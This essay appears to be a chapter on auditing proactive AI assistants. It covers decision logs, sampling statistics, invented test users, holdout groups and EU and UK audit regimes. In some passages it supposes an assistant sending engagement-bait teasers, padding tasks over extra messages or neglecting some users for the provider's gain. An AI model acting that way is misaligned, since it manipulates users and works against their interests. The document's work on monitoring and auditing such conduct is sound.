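Suppose people open 60% of teasers like "There's something in your inbox you'll want to see" but are later glad of only 15%. They open 30% of deadline reminders and are later glad of 70%. An assistant trained on openings would choose the teaser, and one trained on later satisfaction would choose the reminder. If the provider knows these figures and continues to send more of the teasers, that counts against it. It also counts against the provider if people are much less glad of messages that earn it money than of similar messages that don't.

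The main innocent reason for a low score is that the message carried bad news, such as an overdue bill. Asking people whether they are glad the assistant told them helps, but the provider should still compare messages about overdue bills with messages about other bad news. The provider should also ask people who have left the service.

A high score is weaker evidence in the provider's favour, because people like flattery and tend to defend what they have bought. If Ines says she is glad of the shoe offer but doesn't know that another shop charged €105, her answer can't show that the offer served her. For purchases, the provider should also report how often people returned the product and how often it cost less elsewhere on the day of the message.

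### Watching what happens when the goal is met

An assistant that serves a user's interests should send fewer messages once the user has what they wanted. Suppose Ines gets an average of 1.3 messages a day while her insurance claim is open, 0.4 of them about the claim. When the insurer pays, her total should fall to about 0.9. If it stays at 1.3 because sleep tips and shop offers replace the claim reminders, the assistant may be sending messages to meet a quota.

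The overseer can't draw a conclusion from one person's total, because Ines may have started planning a holiday the same week. The overseer needs to compare several hundred users whose claims were paid with a similar group whose claims were still open during the same weeks, so that Christmas bills affect both groups equally. A daily cap can also create a false alarm. If claim reminders had been using up Ines's three messages a day, useful messages that the cap used to block will now get through. The overseer can use the assistant's records to tell these cases apart, because useful messages should still meet the usual threshold for interrupting her. If the assistant gave the new messages a lower estimated chance of being wanted, the provider has in effect added its own gain to the rule.

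A provider can also avoid the drop by drawing out the job. An assistant could file the claim in one go, or spread the work over six messages that each bring Ines back to the app. An overseer should therefore track how many messages the assistant sends for each claim, booking or bill it settles. Harder tasks need more messages, so the overseer must compare tasks of the same kind. If an ordinary claim took three messages in September and takes six in December, with the same insurer and the same form, the provider should have to explain the increase.

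## Auditing a deployed agent

Only the provider holds the data needed to test for divided loyalty, and a provider that runs the tests itself can stop when it dislikes the results. In an audit, an outsider chooses the tests, sees the data and reports what the agent has done.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the invented assistant has an audit every three months. The team includes a statistician, a data protection lawyer and a clinician who can judge messages about health. The provider pays, but a regulator picks the team so that the provider can't choose the most lenient one. The team can read the decision rule and the model's instructions, search the log, rerun past decisions and question staff. It can't browse anyone's inbox. The audit has six steps:

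1. Before anyone sees the data, the auditor and the provider write down what counts as a banned message, which groups of users to examine separately, and which results will stop a type of message.
2. The auditor checks that the log is complete.
3. Readers judge a random sample of messages.
4. The auditor runs invented users through situations that are rare in real life.
5. The auditor compares users who get unprompted messages with a holdout group, a random set of users who don't.
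6. The auditor publishes the results, the provider acts on them, and the auditor checks the repair with new data.

A provider will usually offer the figures it already has, such as the agent's accuracy, task completion and usage. In March 2026, a workshop on proactive agents at the information research conference CHIIR concluded that such figures capture only part of what matters. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju and colleagues, 2026) points out that a response can be correct but mistimed, or useful but intrusive. It also suggests judging the cumulative effect of interventions over time, since a single helpful reply reveals little about dependence or overuse.

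The workshop's list of things to measure includes whether a message was warranted, how much mental effort it demanded, whether the user could contest it, and whether she trusts the agent about as much as it deserves. The report includes no tested scales for these, so an auditor has to define something to count for each one.

### A log that includes the silences

The assistant makes 100,000 decisions a day and sends a message at 26,000 of them. The log needs an entry for every decision. For the clash in Ines's calendar, two of the entries might look like this:

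| Entry | 11.00 | 14.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | Client's email, calendar | Client's email, calendar |
| Permission | May raise appointments | May raise appointments |
| Versions | Rule 12, model of 3 November | Rule 12, model of 3 November |
| Chance that Ines wants a message | 60% | 70% |
| Payment to the provider | None | None |
| Decision | Wait, because she is in a meeting | Send a full message |
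| Text | None | "Your client meeting now overlaps with physiotherapy on Thursday. Shall I propose half past four?" |
| Reaction | None | Accepted at 14.20 |

Kaur and colleagues recommend that systems decide explicitly when to remain passive. This would also make silences easier to log, because there may be no decision to record if the software does nothing whenever the model generates no suggestion.

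An auditor can't tell from sent messages alone whether the agent neglects some users. Suppose 18,000 users write their emails in English and 2,000 in Polish. In one month the agent warns 900 English-language users and 100 Polish-language users about a calendar clash. That is 5% of each group, so the agent appears to treat them equally. But in the complete log, the English-language users have 1,000 clashes and the Polish-language users, many of whom work changing shifts, have 400. The agent flagged 90% of the first group's clashes and only 25% of the second's.

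Even a complete log covers only what the assistant noticed. If the assistant misread a Polish email about a new shift, the log entry would show no change. The auditor should therefore use ordinary calendar software to find clashes in a sample of accounts, then compare the number found with the number in the log.

A provider could also alter the log. One precaution is to send the auditor a short code every night, calculated from that day's entries. Any later change to the entries would produce a different code, so the auditor could detect it. This doesn't stop the provider from writing false entries in the first place.

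At about 2 kilobytes an entry, a year of decisions would take up roughly 73 gigabytes, which is small enough to include the agent's decisions not to send a message. Privacy is a better reason than storage to limit the log. The log can link to an email instead of copying it, and the provider can delete the text of messages after six months while keeping the times, versions and estimates.

### Reading a random sample

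Suppose readers check 3,000 randomly chosen messages and find no banned ones. If one message in 1,000 were banned, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no cases, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the size of the sample.

At a rate just below 1 in 1,000, the invented assistant would still send almost 26 banned messages a day. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by early November. If each of them got 1.3 messages a day, the same rate would mean about 14,300 banned messages a day.

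The acceptable rate of harmful messages depends on how much harm each could do. An unlabelled advert does limited harm, but a message that reveals a pregnancy on a shared screen may do a great deal. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, an auditor would need a sample of 300,000 messages with no harmful ones. At two minutes per message, people would take 10,000 hours to read them. For severe harms, the auditor needs software that searches all the messages, as well as tests on invented users.

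Readers also miss some banned messages. If they miss one in five, finding none in a sample of 3,000 supports only an upper limit of 1 in 800 on the rate of banned messages. The auditor can measure how often readers miss them by secretly adding known banned messages to the sample.

The sample should also cover the whole quarter, at about 33 messages a day, because otherwise the provider could behave well only during the week of the audit. But if a faulty update made 1% of messages harmful for a single day, people reading the sample would have only about a 28% chance of seeing any of them. The provider therefore also needs automatic alarms for sudden problems, since sampling is better suited to lasting ones.

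### Invented users and donated histories

Auditors can test an agent with invented users, which exposes no one to harm. They don't have to wait for a real user to become suicidal, receive a forged invoice and lose her job in the same week. They give each invented user a mailbox, a calendar and watch data, then change one fact at a time.

The auditor can also use this method to test whether users can refuse. The auditor could set up 300 invented users, have all of them tap "Stop these" on a sleep tip, and wait a month. If none gets another tip about sleep, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that refusals fail for fewer than 1% of users like these.

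Automated accounts have exposed false explanations on social media that an auditor would have missed by only reading the explanations. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

Invented users can't show how often something happens to real users or how they feel about it. Small choices, such as an account's settings or how long it stays active, can also change the result. An agent may treat a new account differently from one with a year of memories, so the auditor should keep some invented accounts active permanently. The provider shouldn't know which accounts these are.

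In data donation, real users download their own histories and give them to the auditor, who then doesn't have to rely on the provider for a copy. But people who donate are probably more interested in technology, or more annoyed, than other users, so the auditor can't use their histories to establish how common a problem is among all users. The histories may also contain other people's words.

Donated histories are especially useful for checking the log. If 200 users donate a month of messages, the auditor can look up about 7,800 messages in the log. A missing message would show that the log is incomplete. The check works best if the provider doesn't know who the donors are until it has handed over the log.

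### Holding out 1,000 users

The provider needs a holdout group to find out whether the messages make people's lives better, because none of these methods measures that. The provider randomly chooses 1,000 of the 20,000 users and sends them no unprompted messages for six months, except fraud warnings. The assistant still responds to their requests as usual. At the end, both groups answer the same questions about their well-being.

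The smallest difference that such a comparison can reliably detect is

2.8 × √(1/1,000 + 1/19,000) ≈ 0.09 standard deviations

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a difference of this size. So the comparison could detect an effect about as large as the fall in loneliness among people who went without AI assistants for two weeks.

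The calculation assumes that everyone answers. If only half of each group does, the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.13. If everyone also answers the same questions at the start, and their first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7, the smallest detectable difference falls from 0.09 to about 0.065.

Based on the earlier figures, the assistant saves the average user 0.6 minutes a day, so that user would lose less than two hours over six months in the holdout. Some would lose much more, for instance by missing an insurance deadline, so everyone in the holdout needs to know they are in it and be able to leave.

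People in the holdout will also notice that they aren't getting messages, and some may do worse because they expected messages or had come to rely on them. The provider should therefore assign some new users to the holdout when they join, as well as taking messages away from existing users.

### Harm that an average hides

Suppose the messages raise the well-being of 19,600 users by 0.03 standard deviations and lower that of the other 400 by a full standard deviation, which is a serious harm. The average still rises by about 0.01 standard deviations, so a provider could truthfully report that its messages do no harm on average.

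Counting the unhappiest users barely helps. If 5% of people would score below some very low mark without the messages, about 5.1% would with them, a change too small for a survey of 20,000 people to detect reliably.

The auditor has to examine the 400 separately, and so has to guess beforehand who they might be. Reasonable guesses include people who are bereaved, in debt or awake most nights talking to the assistant. With 20 of the 400 in the holdout, a comparison within this group could detect a difference as small as about 0.64 standard deviations, enough to reveal the harm in this example. If the provider placed 100 of them in the holdout, the comparison could detect a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations.

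Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If an auditor examines twenty groups that the messages don't affect, one will probably look harmed just by chance. Naming four or five groups in advance is better, with apparent harm to any other group treated as a lead for the next audit.

Random samples of messages have a similar weakness. If one in 50 of the messages sent to those 400 users is harmful, the overall rate is 1 in 2,500, and a random sample of 3,000 has a 30% chance of containing no harmful messages. If the readers drew all 3,000 from messages to those 400 users, they could expect to find about 60 harmful ones.

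### Reading private messages without a second intrusion

When Ines gave her assistant access to her mail, she didn't agree to let an auditor read about her knee. Removing her name from a message helps only a little, because few people have a client meeting and physiotherapy on the same Thursday afternoon, and those details could still identify her.

An auditor can answer most questions without anyone reading messages. The auditor can send the provider a program that counts, for example, how often people with debts get offers from shops, and can watch it run on the provider's computers. Only totals leave those computers, and none for groups below a minimum size, such as 20 people.

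For questions about wording, software can search all the messages first and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers. The reviewers still need to read a random sample of the rest, because such filters miss some problems. In the experiment described earlier on agents in group chats, the second AI model missed about one leak in six.

The people reading sampled messages should see each message and the kinds of data behind it, but not the underlying emails. If they take at most one message from each user, a sample of 3,000 covers 15% of users, and each of those users has one message read out of about 117 in a quarter. Users could opt out, and the others should be able to see in the app's history when someone has read one of their messages. The auditor should then compare the totals for people who opted out with those for everyone else, in case the people with the most to hide are also the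 ones the agent treats worst.

Encryption with a key that only the user holds, which Meta plans to offer for Muse, would prevent most of this auditing. The user's own phone could still check messages against a list of banned messages and report only the number of matches. Beyond that, the auditor would depend on histories donated by users and on invented users.

### What the EU's audits have achieved

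The largest trial of compulsory audits is under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. A service with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, according to Google's response to one such audit (2025). For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend improvements, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

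Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services under the DSA in August 2026. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA has no category for AI services. How far this classification covers a text message from a Dot is debatable, because the message doesn't answer a search.

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 of 23 platforms received negative overall opinions in the second round of audits under the Act, published in late 2025. Most of those platforms failed on only a few duties. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG carries out some of these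 audits itself.

The improvement may be partly an illusion, as the case of X suggests. In the first round of audits, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on how a platform managed its risks to society. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was investigating. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes this case and reports that most of the first auditors checked mainly whether the right procedures and documents existed. X defended its refusal by arguing that the Commission might later contradict FTI. That is possible, but by the same reasoning a company could ignore its auditor whenever it is in serious trouble.

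Solarova and colleagues studied the first public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The platforms are not allowed to use profiling to target adverts at users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. YouTube's auditors said they had confirmed that it sorted adults from minors "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures. Meta's auditors accepted the ages users stated. TikTok's auditors were the most candid. They admitted that they couldn't obtain enough evidence about every change to its recommendations during the year, and they gave TikTok a negative conclusion, the worst result of any platform. Confidential appendices may contain better evidence, and later audits may have improved.

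Relying on a company's own data is a common weakness in audits. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audit reports of nineteen services and found significant difficulties in verifying the platforms' disclosures. An audit of an agent should therefore include tests that don't depend on the provider's claims. An auditor who can't verify something should say so and give the provider a deadline to make it verifiable.

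The Digital Services Act risk reports have had some effect. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) write that most companies compared their protection of children with the Commission's guidelines in the 2026 round, and that Google added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But they note that the reports don't address whether the companies keep users safe. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and the site still refuses to check ages across its whole service.

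### What researchers have been able to see

The DSA also gives approved researchers a right to request data that isn't public, which would include an agent's messages. This right has achieved much less so far. The process opened in October 2025. National authorities had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In mid-September, Bruns reported from a conference talk that the authorities had approved none (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

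In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. After about 80 working days, they learned that they had failed five of the seven conditions for access. They hadn't proved that they were qualified researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. They don't blame the authorities, and they accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards.

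Those safeguards would matter even more for messages based on people's inboxes. But the process is too slow to be the main check on an agent that changes every few weeks. Researchers have also asked for data on the experiments that platforms run on their users. For a proactive agent, that might be the most valuable request, because totals from such experiments reveal a lot about the messages without revealing much about any one person.

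### The voluntary scheme for Muse

Britain has chosen a faster and looser arrangement. When Meta launched Muse there in November, it committed to what the ICO calls "a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme", so that the regulator can scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. The announcement doesn't specify what Meta will report, how often, or how much will be made public.

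The CMA is separately reviewing how Muse works in practice. It and the other regulators have published a form where people can describe their experience of Muse or any other agent. The form can reveal problems that no auditor thought to look for, but it can't measure how common they are, and people can report only what they notice. If 400 people each received one harmful message and 1% filled in the form, the regulators would get four reports.

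The main objection to a voluntary scheme is that the company can leave it or ignore it. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying its platforms, a year later. Meta also took a system for measuring adverts through a voluntary ICO programme, but disagreed with the regulator, which concluded that the system still needed users' consent. *Meta questions UK ICO’s stance after cookie-alternative analysis* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that Meta complained that such programmes should promote innovation and not just give advice on compliance.

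There is also a good case for voluntary schemes, because a regulator can start at once and see a product while the company can still change it cheaply. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a voluntary model in which the regulator influences the design of AI products before they process anyone's data. That is a regulator's account of its own work, but Britain also offers an example. After talks with the British regulator, the ICO, Meta decided to ask British users for consent to targeted adverts, a change that the ICO (2025) welcomed.

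The ICO can still use its legal powers, which gives Meta a reason to cooperate. The scheme would be more convincing if the ICO published the list of measures and the dates of reports, and publicly promised to announce it if Meta withdrew. The list should include complete decision logs and a holdout group, because outsiders can't create either afterwards.

### What should follow from a bad result

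The provider and the auditor need to agree on the response before they know the result, when neither can tell whom it will hurt. For the invented assistant, the agreement could say:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One message that could cause severe harm, such as advice to change a dose | Pause that type the same day, warn those who received it and tell the regulator |
| Other banned messages at a rate clearly above 1 in 1,000 | Pause that type until a new sample of 3,000 is clean |
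| Users wanted fewer than 25% of the messages of one routine type | Send them only to people who ask for them |
| Lower well-being than in the holdout, overall or in a group named beforehand | Stop routine messages to those affected, tell them why and report it |
| Donated messages missing from the log | Treat the audit as failed and tell the regulator |

Seven or more banned messages in a sample of 3,000 count as "clearly above" and justify a pause. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of that size would contain three on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. A count of one to six is inconclusive, so the readers should draw a larger sample while the messages continue. The 25% in the third row is the break-even point for routine messages calculated earlier.

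Pausing one type of message is better than switching off the agent, which would also stop fraud warnings. But a pause can still harm people who rely on the messages. If the provider stops bill reminders, it should tell users at once, for example, "We have paused bill reminders. Please check your due dates yourself." Anyone who received a harmful message also needs to know what was wrong with it and which of their data the agent used.

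In Britain and the EU, a company must generally report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The bank balances that Muse sent to a Meta employee were probably a personal data breach only if they belonged to another customer. With a log that records the source of every figure, the company could find out whose balances they were before the deadline.

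The agreement should also prevent the provider from doing what X did. The provider may reject a recommendation, but it has to publish its reasons and send them to the regulator. It can't replace the auditor until the auditor has checked the repairs using messages sent after they were made.
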